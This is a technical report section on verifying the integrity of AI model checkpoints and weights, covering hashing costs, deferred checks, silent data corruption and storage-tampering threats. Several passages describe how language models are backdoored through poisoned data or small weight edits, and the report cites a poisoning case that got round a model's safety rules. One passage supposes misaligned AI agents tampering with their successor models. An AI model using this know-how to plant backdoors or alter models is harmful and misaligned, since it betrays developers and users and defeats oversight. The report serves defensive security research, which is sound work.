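| Update the tree after every 4 KiB block | 7.5 billion | 1.9 hours |
| Build the tree once from 4 KiB blocks | 268 million | 4 minutes |
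| Update the tree after every 4 MiB block | 4.7 million | 4 seconds |
| Hash the data itself with SHA-256 | none | 17 minutes |

With either of the faster methods, hashing the data takes longer than maintaining the tree. Even a plain list of digests requires this hashing, unless encryption already produces MACs. Machines can also divide the hashing freely among themselves, because different parts of a new tree don't depend on each other. Sixty machines with equal shares would need about 17 seconds.

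### Why PAC's gains may not carry over

Much of PAC's speed came from skipping updates that newer writes had overridden. It was 2.5 times as fast as immediate updates in its main test, but only 2 times as fast when Burke and colleagues made the access less skewed.

A checkpoint writes every block once, so no entry in PAC's queue replaces another. The queue held 1,024 entries in the tests, each covering one 4 KiB block, so the first 4 MiB of a checkpoint would fill it in about a hundredth of a second at 500 MB/s. After that, each write would have to wait for the background thread to finish an update, and the speed would drop to about 164 MB/s. Burke and colleagues acknowledge that PAC with a full queue works essentially like a system with immediate updates.

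A longer queue would only postpone the slowdown until the flush at the end of the save. In *From Detection to Recovery*, most machines wrote about 26 GB per checkpoint, and a save took about 18 seconds. PAC would need more than two and a half minutes for 26 GB. This delay might be acceptable, because the next checkpoint was more than two hours away, but deferring the updates would have no benefit.

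PAC currently updates the tree for one queue entry at a time, but a version that combined updates could need fewer hashes. If the queue held 1,024 neighbouring blocks that form a complete part of the tree, the machine could compute the 1,023 nodes above them in that part and then continue up the remaining 18 levels. That would take 1,041 hashes instead of 28,672. Deferring writes would then help, because the machine could combine their updates. Burke and colleagues did not test this version.

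### Choosing a method for each kind of file

Finished weights need only a signed manifest, plus a fixed hash tree if a program reads parts of the files at different times. The server should hash the data while loading it, either on enough CPU cores to keep up with the storage or on the GPU.

A checkpoint needs one registered root for the whole save and should also have digests for individual tensors. At ByteDance, separate clusters regularly test the latest checkpoint, often from another data centre. Chen and colleagues found that these clusters fetch thousands of small tensors and spend most of the time waiting for network replies. With only a whole-file digest, they would have to download everything before they could check one tensor. Fetching a separate proof for each tensor could add more waiting, so it would be better to download the full list of tensor digests once and check it against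 the root.

For some newer checkpoint methods, a fixed list for each save would not be enough. *LayerCheck* (2026) saves only some of a model's layers each time during later training. In tests on one dataset, this reduced total stored data by an average factor of 17 compared with LowDiff, another checkpoint method. There is much less to hash, but a complete checkpoint then consists of layers from different saves, so the customer has to keep a current list of which version of each layer belongs to it. Otherwise, a provider could return an older version of a layer, and its digest would still be valid.

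An append-only tree suits the training log and takes little computation. Hashing takes more computation if developers also keep logits, the raw predictions a model makes before it converts them to probabilities. Chen and colleagues describe a run that saved 2 GB of logits per machine at every step for debugging. Over the 200 steps between checkpoints, this came to about 400 GB per machine, compared with 7 GB for each machine's share of the checkpoint. Hashing the logits would still take only about a quarter of one core. The log should contain only the digests of these files.

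These estimates combine hashing speeds from small tests with storage speeds from systems whose integrity-check overhead has not been published. Researchers could test the estimates by running the MLPerf checkpoint benchmark with and without hashing, on confidential virtual machines and with thousands of writers. They would need to measure how long the GPUs wait during a save and a restart, including the time to collect the digests and register the root. An easier first step would be to repeat Kliukovkin's download test on storage that delivers 10 GB/s per machine.

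## When a late check comes too late

If a cluster loads a checkpoint faster than it can hash it, the accelerators (GPUs or similar processors) can either wait for the check or start work on data that may fail it. Starting early is reasonable only if the operator can undo everything that happens before the check finishes. Operators can usually undo part of a training run, but they can never undo an answer sent to a user. Some files can cause damage even earlier, while the program is still opening them.

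### Files that run code when a program opens them

Many checkpoints use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and these can include calls to functions named in the file. An attacker who alters the file can make it run a system command as soon as the training software opens the checkpoint.

A deferred check doesn't help here, because the command has the same privileges as the training software. It can copy the disk key out of memory or switch off the check that would have exposed it.

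Safetensors, a format from the model-sharing company Hugging Face, avoids this problem. The file starts with a table that gives the name, shape and position of each tensor, and the rest is raw numbers. An altered safetensors file can still contain harmful weights, but they have no effect until a program computes with them. Since version 2.6, PyTorch's standard loading function has by default rejected pickle files that call functions outside an approved list. The loader still interprets unverified instructions, so a bug in it could let an attack through.

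Training checkpoints are harder to move to safetensors than finished weights, because they often store settings and other Python objects alongside the numbers. A model's folder may also contain Python scripts that the loading program runs. These parts are usually small, and one core can hash 10 MB in about a hundredth of a second. If these parts have their own digests, operators can check anything that might contain code before the cluster opens it, and consider a late check only for the numbers.

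### Holding back what leaves the cluster

Burke and colleagues suggest a variant of PAC that would delay a read check until the program acts on the outside world. They compare it to the way a modern processor handles memory reads. The processor guesses the result of a slow read, carries on with later instructions and keeps their results provisional. If the guess was right, it makes those results permanent, and otherwise it discards them. In the PAC variant, the operating system would kill the program if the check failed.

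Burke and colleagues propose this as future work and have not built it. They say its success depends on identifying the visible effects of a read accurately and efficiently. This has been difficult in processors too. In 2018, the Spectre attacks showed that discarded work left traces in a processor's cache, from which another program could read secrets.

The visible actions that Burke and colleagues list are disk writes, network requests and changes to shared memory. A training run sends network messages at every step, because its machines combine their gradients (the corrections each has calculated for the weights). Under a strict reading, the run would stop before finishing its first step. The operator would have to treat the whole cluster as one program and hold back only what leaves it:

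1. Each machine loads its part of the checkpoint, starts training and hashes the loaded data in the background.
2. Until every machine has reported a match, the cluster marks any new checkpoint as provisional and doesn't register its root. It also doesn't delete older checkpoints.
3. If all the checks pass, the cluster registers the provisional checkpoint and resumes normal deletion.
4. If one check fails, all the machines discard their steps and load a good checkpoint.

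All the machines have to roll back because a false value on one affects the combined gradients and reaches the others within a step. Deletion has to wait because training software often removes old checkpoints automatically, and one of them may be the only good copy left.

A five-minute check would finish before the first save if checkpoints were ten minutes apart, the median interval that Lockwood found. If they were 30 to 40 seconds apart, as SNIA forecasts for very large clusters, seven to ten provisional checkpoints would accumulate before the check finished.

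ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, already uses late checks and rollback against a different problem, silent data corruption, in which hardware produces a wrong result without any error signal. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called AEGIS that runs quick tests on selected calculations during training. It queues suspicious ones and checks them further while the GPU would otherwise be idle, or in a short slot reserved at the end of the step. If it confirms an error, the run goes back to the previous checkpoint. On jobs with around 10,000 GPUs, AEGIS slowed training by 0.86%.

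AEGIS shows that a large training run can continue while checks are pending and then discard the bad steps. But it detects GPU faults, which is easier than detecting attacks, because an attacker can choose when to act and can interfere with the checking program.

### Five minutes on 10,000 accelerators

Suppose a cluster of 10,000 accelerators waits five minutes for a check each time it loads a checkpoint. The wait costs

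10,000 × 5/60 ≈ 833 accelerator-hours

per load. Large runs load checkpoints often. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) cites 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours. A five-minute wait after each would have added up to 35 hours, 2.7% of the run.

If the cluster trains during the check instead, it loses those 833 accelerator-hours only when the check fails. It may also have to spend time removing provisional files and confirming that nothing left the cluster. Let p be the probability that a check fails and K the accelerator-hours that this cleaning up takes. The expected cost of a late check is then

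p × (833 + K)

Reloading from a good copy takes the same work either way, so it doesn't affect the comparison. If cleaning up occupies the whole cluster for an hour, K is 10,000.

| Share of checks that fail | Expected cost of waiting | Expected cost of a late check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 833 accelerator-hours | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 833 | 11 |
| 1 in 100 | 833 | 108 |
| 1 in 13 | 833 | 833 |

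If nothing has left the cluster, a late check therefore takes much less computing time unless failures are common. The formula leaves out losses such as a stolen key or a harmful answer to a user, and one of these could outweigh years of saved computing time.

The saving also depends on the five-minute wait, roughly the time one core needs to hash 351 GB, the smallest load per machine in ByteDance's five runs. A cluster can mostly avoid this wait by hashing on several cores while the data arrives. If a two-second delay remains, 10,000 accelerators lose less than six accelerator-hours in total. A late check could save no more than that, which would hardly justify the extra software for holding back saves and deletions.

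### Evaluating, distilling, serving and releasing

Evaluating an unverified checkpoint is usually as easy to undo as training from it, because the operator can delete the scores. This stops being true once somebody acts on the scores, for example by approving the model or deleting a rival checkpoint. The integrity check must come before any evaluation that gives the model tools and an internet connection, because the model can send messages or change other systems during the test.

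Developers also train new models on the outputs of existing ones, a practice known as distillation. If the first model's checkpoint turns out to be false, the developer can delete its outputs and retrain the second model. This may take weeks of computing time, and it works only if the developer recorded which checkpoint produced which outputs, because otherwise they can't tell which later models the false checkpoint affected.

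A late check has little value for a server that answers users. If the server holds back its first answer until the check passes, users wait about as long as they would if it checked first. If it answers immediately, the operator can't take the answer back if the check fails, and the user may already have run any code it contained. An operator can avoid the delay by keeping requests on servers that have already passed the check until the new one is ready.

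Releasing weights is the hardest step to reverse, because other people keep their own copies and build on them. The publisher can issue a correction but can't make anyone delete their copy.

| Use | What the operator does if the check fails | Latest safe time for the check |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a file that can run code | rebuild the machine and replace its keys | before opening the file |
| Opening a file of numbers | clear the memory | before an irreversible use |
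| Resuming training | discard the steps and load a good checkpoint | before registering a new checkpoint or deleting old ones |
| Evaluating without tools | delete the scores | before anyone acts on them |
| Training another model on the outputs | delete the outputs and retrain | before that model's training starts |
| Serving users | warn the users | before the first answer |
| Releasing the weights | publish a correction | before the upload |

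### The Pythia checkpoints with the wrong contents

Pythia is a set of open models that the research group EleutherAI published with intermediate checkpoints, so that others could study how models change during training. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) compared six Pythia models at eight points in training. Before using any file, Xun's software computed its digest and checked that no two checkpoints of a model had the same one. Pythia-2.8B failed this test because checkpoints with different step numbers contained identical weights.

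Li (2026), in *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, traced five published generations of this model. Each had two variants, one trained on a standard dataset and one on a version with duplicate documents removed. The standard variant was corrupt in the last three generations. In the newest, the error depended on the file format. In two formats, every checkpoint held the same weights, which were almost those of a fully trained model. In the third, each checkpoint was a copy of the deduplicated variant at the same step.

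A researcher who loaded the first kind of file would have found no change over training, while one who loaded the second kind would have seen a normal learning curve for the wrong model. The files had plausible sizes and opened without errors, so checking their size or whether they loaded would have missed the fault, as Xun points out.

Neither account suggests an attack. A signature might not have helped, because if EleutherAI had signed these files after the mix-up, every digest would have matched the manifest. Xun found the fault by comparing the files with each other, using the rule that training changes the weights. Xun's check ran before the experiments on this model, so replacing the files was enough. A researcher who found the fault after publication would have had to correct a paper that others might already have cited.

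### Silent data corruption in large runs

Faulty processors can put wrong numbers into a checkpoint before the storage provider receives it. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites six interruptions that Meta attributed to silent corruption during the 54 days of Llama 3 training, and Google's estimate that such an event would affect Gemini training every week or two. At ByteDance, Lei and colleagues found 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours. The last column of the table scales these figures to a cluster of 10,000 GPUs.

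| Training runs | Reported events | Rate for 10,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini (estimate) | one every one to two weeks | cluster size not given |
| Llama 3 | 6 interruptions in 54 days | one every 15 days |
| ByteDance, all incidents | 18 in 35 million GPU-hours | one every 8 days |
| ByteDance, incidents that caused a visible failure | 3 in 35 million GPU-hours | one every 49 days |

Meta's six cases all interrupted the run, so the fairest comparison is with the three visible failures at ByteDance. ByteDance's other 15 incidents caused none, and without AEGIS the runs might have continued and saved the results. Meta's figure could leave out many similar cases.

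Factory tests miss some faulty chips. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) estimates that about 1,000 per million chips in Google's fleet can cause silent corruption. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 chips would contain about ten faulty ones. Chips also wear out. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters and found that about 40% of the faults appeared around a year after installation.

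A digest doesn't detect these errors if the machine computes it after they occur. Suppose a faulty circuit flips one bit in a weight's exponent, changing the weight from 0.01 to 0.16. The machine then saves and hashes 0.16, so the digest matches every time somebody loads the file, even from a copy at another provider.

Storage seems to cause fewer accidental errors, because disks and networks add codes that detect or repair changed bits. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* cites a 2007 study at the physics laboratory CERN in which 128 MB out of 97 petabytes became corrupt, an average of about 1.3 kilobytes per terabyte. That hardware is now almost twenty years old. Memory has similar protection, and Zheng and colleagues rule out memory as a source of the corruption they saw. But Lei and colleagues, also at ByteDance, found one faulty memory chip that changed a single bit without triggering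 its error-correcting code.

Digests can detect a wrong calculation if two machines do the same work. When Zheng and colleagues suspect a fault, they give two halves of a cluster identical data and compare digests of the intermediate results. This slows the test run by 3%. The comparison requires every operation to give exactly the same bits on healthy hardware. Meeting this requirement changed the time per training step by less than 0.01%.

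The stored checkpoint's digest also helps in such an investigation. In one case, ByteDance's engineers started ten runs from the same checkpoint, and the loss jumped in six of them, at different steps. If the digest matches at each start, the engineers can rule out changes in storage and look for a faulty machine or a software error.

### Why the run can't simply continue

Training sometimes recovers from a wrong value by itself, but an operator who continues after a failed check can't tell from a normal loss whether it has. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) corrupted calculations in two small models, with 124 and 135 million parameters. Many errors caused a large jump in the loss that faded as training continued. Errors in the queries and keys, the values a model uses to decide which earlier words matter, barely changed the loss at first but left the largest difference at the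 end. These errors were random, and an attacker could choose changes that last.

The later the system detects an error, the more training it has to repeat. If it detects the error within a step, it may only have to repeat that step. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) reports that this limited the damage in tests on models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. If the system detects the error before the next save, it can return to the previous checkpoint. Zheng and colleagues estimate that a GPU that visibly disturbs the loss in only one step in 10,000 will have spoiled ten or more checkpoints by the time anyone notices.

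### Keeping a good copy

After such a long delay, the operator needs a checkpoint from before the first error. The K2 Team usually kept one for every 5,000 steps. If the team had discovered an error 10,000 steps after the error began, it might have had to repeat up to 15,000 steps, or 3.3% of its 450,000-step run. If training is exactly repeatable, engineers can find the newest good checkpoint by repeating the training between saved checkpoints on healthy machines and comparing the resulting digests with the stored ones. The first mismatch shows between which two checkpoints the error began.

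If the storage provider alters or deletes a checkpoint, the operator needs a second copy that the provider can't reach. Many storage services offer a retention lock, which blocks anyone from deleting or overwriting a file before a set date. A lock protects against a faulty cleaning script or a thief who has the customer's password, but much less against the provider, whose own software enforces it.

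A copy with an independent company covers that case. The customer doesn't have to trust the second company's storage, because the same root hash exposes a false copy from either company. The customer should send the copy directly from the cluster, or check it on the way, so that an altered file doesn't replace a good one. For a model the size of Kimi K3, a checkpoint of about 39 TB would take under nine hours to send over a 10-gigabit connection. A daily copy is feasible, so a customer who lost all the local copies would have to repeat little more than a day of training.

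The second copy must also come from the same training run. Li found that the two oldest generations of Pythia-2.8B were intact but appeared to come from a different run than the later ones. They therefore couldn't replace the corrupt files, even though the model had the same size and almost the same name. Li reports that EleutherAI has begun fixing the files.

### A test with a deliberately altered checkpoint

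Engineers could test late checking by changing one tensor in a checkpoint just before a cluster restarts. They would let training run until the check failed, then list everything that had left the cluster by then, including saves, deletions, test results and messages. One forgotten connection could be enough to put something on that list. If the list was empty and the cluster returned to a good checkpoint in many such trials, late checking would be safe for that training setup.

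Operators would also have to publish how often checkpoint loads fail a digest check. The studies of silent corruption count faulty hardware, which is of little use for estimating p in the formula above. The length of the wait after loading matters even more. If hashing during the load reduces that wait to a few seconds on a full-size cluster, operators have little reason to let training start on unverified data.

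## Is altered storage a likely route of attack?

The value of integrity checks also depends on how much risk they remove. Banerjee and Aarne rank the ways an attacker could compromise a frontier model. They consider poisoned training data the main danger, partly because an outsider can plant it on the public web without breaking into anything. They give direct changes to weights a lower priority because they think developers would easily notice them. The exception is a model swap, in which an attacker replaces the real model with a poisoned one trained separately. They recommend checksums of the weights and signed checkpoints to protect against swaps.

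### The evidence for ranking poisoned data first

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data, designed to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every model size, the attack worked with 250 documents but not with 100, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training data.

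Earlier studies assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would be an impractical amount for a frontier model. If a fixed number of poisoned samples is enough, a larger dataset makes them harder to find without making the attack harder.

Banerjee and Aarne apply this result to a model with 5 trillion parameters and 100 trillion tokens of training text. They assume that 250 documents of 1,150 tokens each would be enough, and that the developer's filter removes 99.9% of the poison. The attacker then has to plant

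250 × 1,150 / 0.001 ≈ 287 million tokens

This is 0.00029% of the training text. The documents in the experiments were longer, averaging 1,680 tokens, which raises the figure to 420 million. The bigger uncertainty is whether 250 documents would still be enough for a model almost 400 times larger than any Souly and colleagues trained.

A backdoor that produces gibberish is also of limited use to most attackers. Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data so that an 8-billion-parameter model complied with harmful requests after a trigger. But fine-tuning data is mostly private, so this attack usually requires an insider, according to Banerjee and Aarne.

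Backdoors from poisoned data can also fade. In another of the experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch to German. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that later fine-tuning easily overwrites backdoors from poisoned data, while backdoors written directly into the weights last longer. An attacker who alters finished weights in storage may avoid this problem, because no further training follows.

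Someone who poisons the public web can't know whether a developer will collect the poisoned documents, keep them after filtering, or train on enough of them. Banerjee and Aarne call this approach "spray and pray". Someone who controls the storage can choose exactly which weights the server loads. Banerjee and Aarne's ranking therefore makes sense for an attacker with no access to the developer's systems, but is much less convincing for a storage provider.

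A storage provider could also poison the training data if the developer keeps it in rented storage. After the developer filters the data, the provider could insert 250 documents, which would take up less than 2 MB at about four characters per token. Digests of the weights would not reveal this. Banerjee and Aarne recommend rehashing stored datasets regularly. Checking the filtered data against a signed manifest as the training program reads the data would leave the provider less opportunity to alter it.

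### Are direct changes easy to notice?

Banerjee and Aarne base this claim on two crude changes. Pruning sets weights to zero, and the zeros are easy to see. Adding random noise makes the model's predictions worse, so the loss rises sharply above the value the developer logged for that checkpoint. Both changes damage the whole model, whereas an attacker who wants a hidden behaviour has good reason to keep the rest of the model working.

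Recent experiments show that such an attacker may need to change very little of a model. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (Wang, Lu and Li, 2026) reports that changing only six weights put a working backdoor in a small network for reading handwritten digits. In a language model with 494 million parameters, changing 119,300 weights, or 0.02%, was enough, and the model's accuracy at sorting news articles fell from 94.79% to 94.50%. These are small models, but the BadEngram attack changed a similar share of a 176-billion-parameter model, which also behaved almost normally when the trigger was absent.

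Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* that backdooring models of up to 3 billion parameters changed their average benchmark scores by at most 1.7 percentage points and raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 0.43%. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the loss rose by about 0.004. The K2 Team's monitor is triggered by ten losses in a row above 0.97, so a rise from 0.9 to 0.904 would not trigger it.

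Measuring a checkpoint's loss before uploading it cannot reveal a change that the provider makes afterwards. To notice one, the developer would have to test the downloaded copy, which takes more work than hashing it.

The claim that direct changes are easy to notice is therefore wrong for small, targeted edits. The practical advice still holds, because the checksums that Banerjee and Aarne recommend against model swaps would also catch an edit to six weights. Banerjee and Aarne also worry that a malicious system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to a model) could contain a backdoor's trigger, so the manifest should cover the system prompt too.

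They consider integrity checks much harder during training, because the weights keep changing and there is no stable hash to compare them with. This is true of weights in memory, but a saved checkpoint doesn't change, so the developer can still check it every time the run loads it.

### Judging a change that the developer asked for

A developer can't tell from a digest whether an intended change is safe. If a contractor fine-tunes a model, almost every weight may differ from the original, and a valid signature proves only that the file came from the contractor.

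*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) tested whether an AI reviewer could find backdoors in such updates. The main backdoor made the model write code that sent web requests to the wrong host. The reviewer read a description of what the fine-tuning was meant to do and a one-page summary of how the weights had changed. In a comparison condition, the reviewer instead read a summary of how the original and updated models differed when run on six example tasks.

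| Update under review | Flagged from the weights | Flagged from the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Main backdoor, all layers fine-tuned | 40 of 47 | 46 of 47 |
| Main backdoor, in a small add-on to the model | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| Look-alike host name | 11 of 16 | not given |
| Extra web request | 6 of 15 | not given |
| One changed character in the host name | 0 of 12 | not given |
| No backdoor, all layers fine-tuned | 7 of 320 | not given |

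The reviewer often found the main backdoor without knowing its trigger, which is useful because ordinary tests rarely contain the trigger. It did much worse on some of the other backdoors. The updates came from a model with only 270 million parameters, and Bulut didn't test an attacker who tries to evade the review.

Even a false alarm rate of about 2% would be a problem if backdoors are rare. If one update in 1,000 has the main backdoor, the reviewer would raise about 22 false alarms and catch an average of 0.85 backdoors per 1,000 updates. Only about one alarm in 27 would be real, so someone would have to investigate every flagged update.

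Both of Bulut's methods also need a trusted copy of the original model. A developer who only wants to know whether the storage provider altered a file can compare digests instead, which in practice raises no false alarms.

### Employees, stolen passwords and AI agents

Suppose an engineer with permission to save checkpoints loads the file for step 82,000, changes some weights and saves it again. The software computes a new digest and registers a new root, as it does after every save. The next machine checks the file against the root, finds it authentic and fresh, and loads it. A thief with the engineer's password could do the same, and so could an AI agent with the engineer's permissions.

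Banerjee and Aarne consider attacks by insiders moderately likely. Senior executives can often override security controls, and the researchers who train models have direct access to the weights. They also list misaligned AI agents, whose goals differ from what their developers intended. Developers already use models to write code and want to use them to automate AI research, which would give a misaligned model many opportunities to tamper with its successor.

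An insider may not know who the attack is for. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains that recruiters can pretend to work for somebody else and tailor their story to an employee's beliefs. They might also ask for a small favour first and then threaten to report the employee for it.

Storage checks still help if the people who can write files can't also sign them. A storage administrator, or a thief with only the storage password, can then replace a file but can't produce a valid manifest for it. *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (Coalition for Secure AI, 2025) describes storage as a common route for insiders. Different teams usually handle the stages of a model's development and leave the model in storage between stages. The paper recommends signing checkpoints and verifying them before the next stage begins.

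A developer worried about the signers can require two people to approve each signature. For a finished model, Banerjee and Aarne want several people to authorise deployment and someone independent to confirm that the deployed model matches the approved checkpoint. These checks are practical for a few releases a year, but nobody could inspect all of the roughly 1,800 checkpoints from the K2 Team's largest run as the team saved them. The training program could sign its own regular saves, and two people could be required to approve any other change to a checkpoint.

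A tamper-proof log wouldn't stop the engineer, but it would show which account replaced the file and when. If an attacker had used a stolen password, the account would belong to the wrong person, but the time and the earlier digest would still help investigators find the last good version.

### What security frameworks ask for

RAND's report limits its recommendations to theft, copying and mimicry of weights. It calls integrity important but outside its scope. Its five security levels range from protection against amateurs at level 1 to protection against the top-priority operations of the most capable states at level 5. In the report's overview of these levels, the measure closest to a storage check is at level 3, where developers frequently compare a system's configuration with a known good version. This may expose altered software, but it doesn't check the weights.

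In March 2026, the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, published a first draft of a standard for level 5. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) name integrity as an objective alongside secrecy and availability. The table compares the two frameworks' requirements.

| Framework | Stored weights | Buildings and hosting |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, level 1 | encrypt them where possible and log access | a cloud provider's data centre is enough |
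| RAND, level 2 | keep them only on servers and track copies | guards, restricted visits |
| RAND, level 3 | keep them in central storage on dedicated devices | a secure cloud network, regular searches for unauthorised devices |
| RAND, level 4 | isolate the storage, limit outgoing data in hardware, use confidential computing | no other devices near the machines |
| RAND, level 5 | disconnect the storage from outside networks | supervised access for everyone |
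| SL5 draft | keep them in isolated enclaves that run only signed code, with two people approving critical operations | shielded rooms with two vetted people present |

Protection against theft also makes alteration harder, because an attacker who can't reach the weights can't change them. But some of these measures restrict only outgoing data. If a hardware limit lets 1 MB per second out of the storage, a thief needs 18 days to copy Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes. The same limit wouldn't slow an attacker sending in the Wang experiment's edit to 119,300 weights, which would fit in less than a megabyte.

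The SL5 draft requires signatures on the code that runs in the enclaves but has no control for hashing or signing the stored weights. But the draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and processors, and Thiergart and colleagues say that many other controls are necessary. A later version could add a signed manifest without changing the buildings. The draft also requires developers to screen outside data for poisoning, although, according to the draft, no existing method reliably stops a sophisticated attacker.

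The draft's rules on physical access would make attacks like Battering RAM harder at a third-party host. Only people with the highest of the draft's five clearances may enter the protected area unescorted, and two cleared people must be there at all times. A cloud company's technicians would need that clearance or a constant escort. Under the draft, processors should also resist physical tampering.

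Few developers could meet these requirements soon. According to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice at frontier developers falls short of level 5. The group wants developers to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. Until then, most weights will stay in buildings where the developer has limited control over who opens the servers.

### Known incidents

The real-world attack that Banerjee and Aarne describe used data poisoning. In 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Training on this text gave the model a way around its safety rules. The researcher acted alone and had no access to DeepSeek's systems or storage, which supports the view that poisoning is the easiest attack for an outsider.

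RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which someone leaked one of the most capable models of its time. Integrity checks would not have prevented such a leak.

The attackers that Banerjee and Aarne consider most important are states, followed by insiders, AI agents and terrorist groups. Cloud companies are not on this list. They think criminals are unlikely to alter a model, because stealing it or demanding a ransom pays better. The same reasoning applies to a cloud company, although a state could still reach the storage through it.

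Public reports are a poor guide to how often storage providers alter models. A leak becomes visible when the model appears online, and Pliny had reason to publicise the result. An altered file in storage may never come to light, because the customer would need to have a trustworthy digest, check the file against it when loading, and report the failure publicly. Few serving systems check signatures automatically, so many customers would have no way of noticing an alteration. Accidental changes can go unnoticed too, as the mixed-up Pythia checkpoints showed.

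### Evidence that would change the ranking

A confirmed case of a provider altering a customer's weights would move storage up the ranking of likely attack routes, especially if the change passed the customer's ordinary tests. Regular figures on failed digest checks would be stronger evidence than a single case, if developers also reported how many failures remained unexplained after ruling out faulty hardware and mistakes. Millions of checks without a suspicious failure would suggest that attacks on storage are rare, at least against customers who are known to check.

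Researchers could also compare the two attacks directly by planting the same harmless hidden behaviour in copies of one model, using poisoned data for some copies and editing the finished weights of others. The copies with poisoned data would then go through the developer's usual later training, and all the copies would go through its usual tests. If the behaviour rarely survived the training but the edited copies passed the tests, altered storage should be ranked as a more likely route of attack for anyone who can reach the storage. The comparison would need models much larger than 13 billion parameters to settle the question for frontier developers.

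Banerjee and Aarne propose that US intelligence agencies test AI companies' security by attacking it with permission. An agency team could try to alter one tensor in a stored checkpoint before the developer loads it, using only the storage provider's access in some attempts and an employee's stolen password in others. If the digest check stopped every attempt made with the provider's access but none made with the stolen password, the developer should next spend money on controlling who can write and sign checkpoints.
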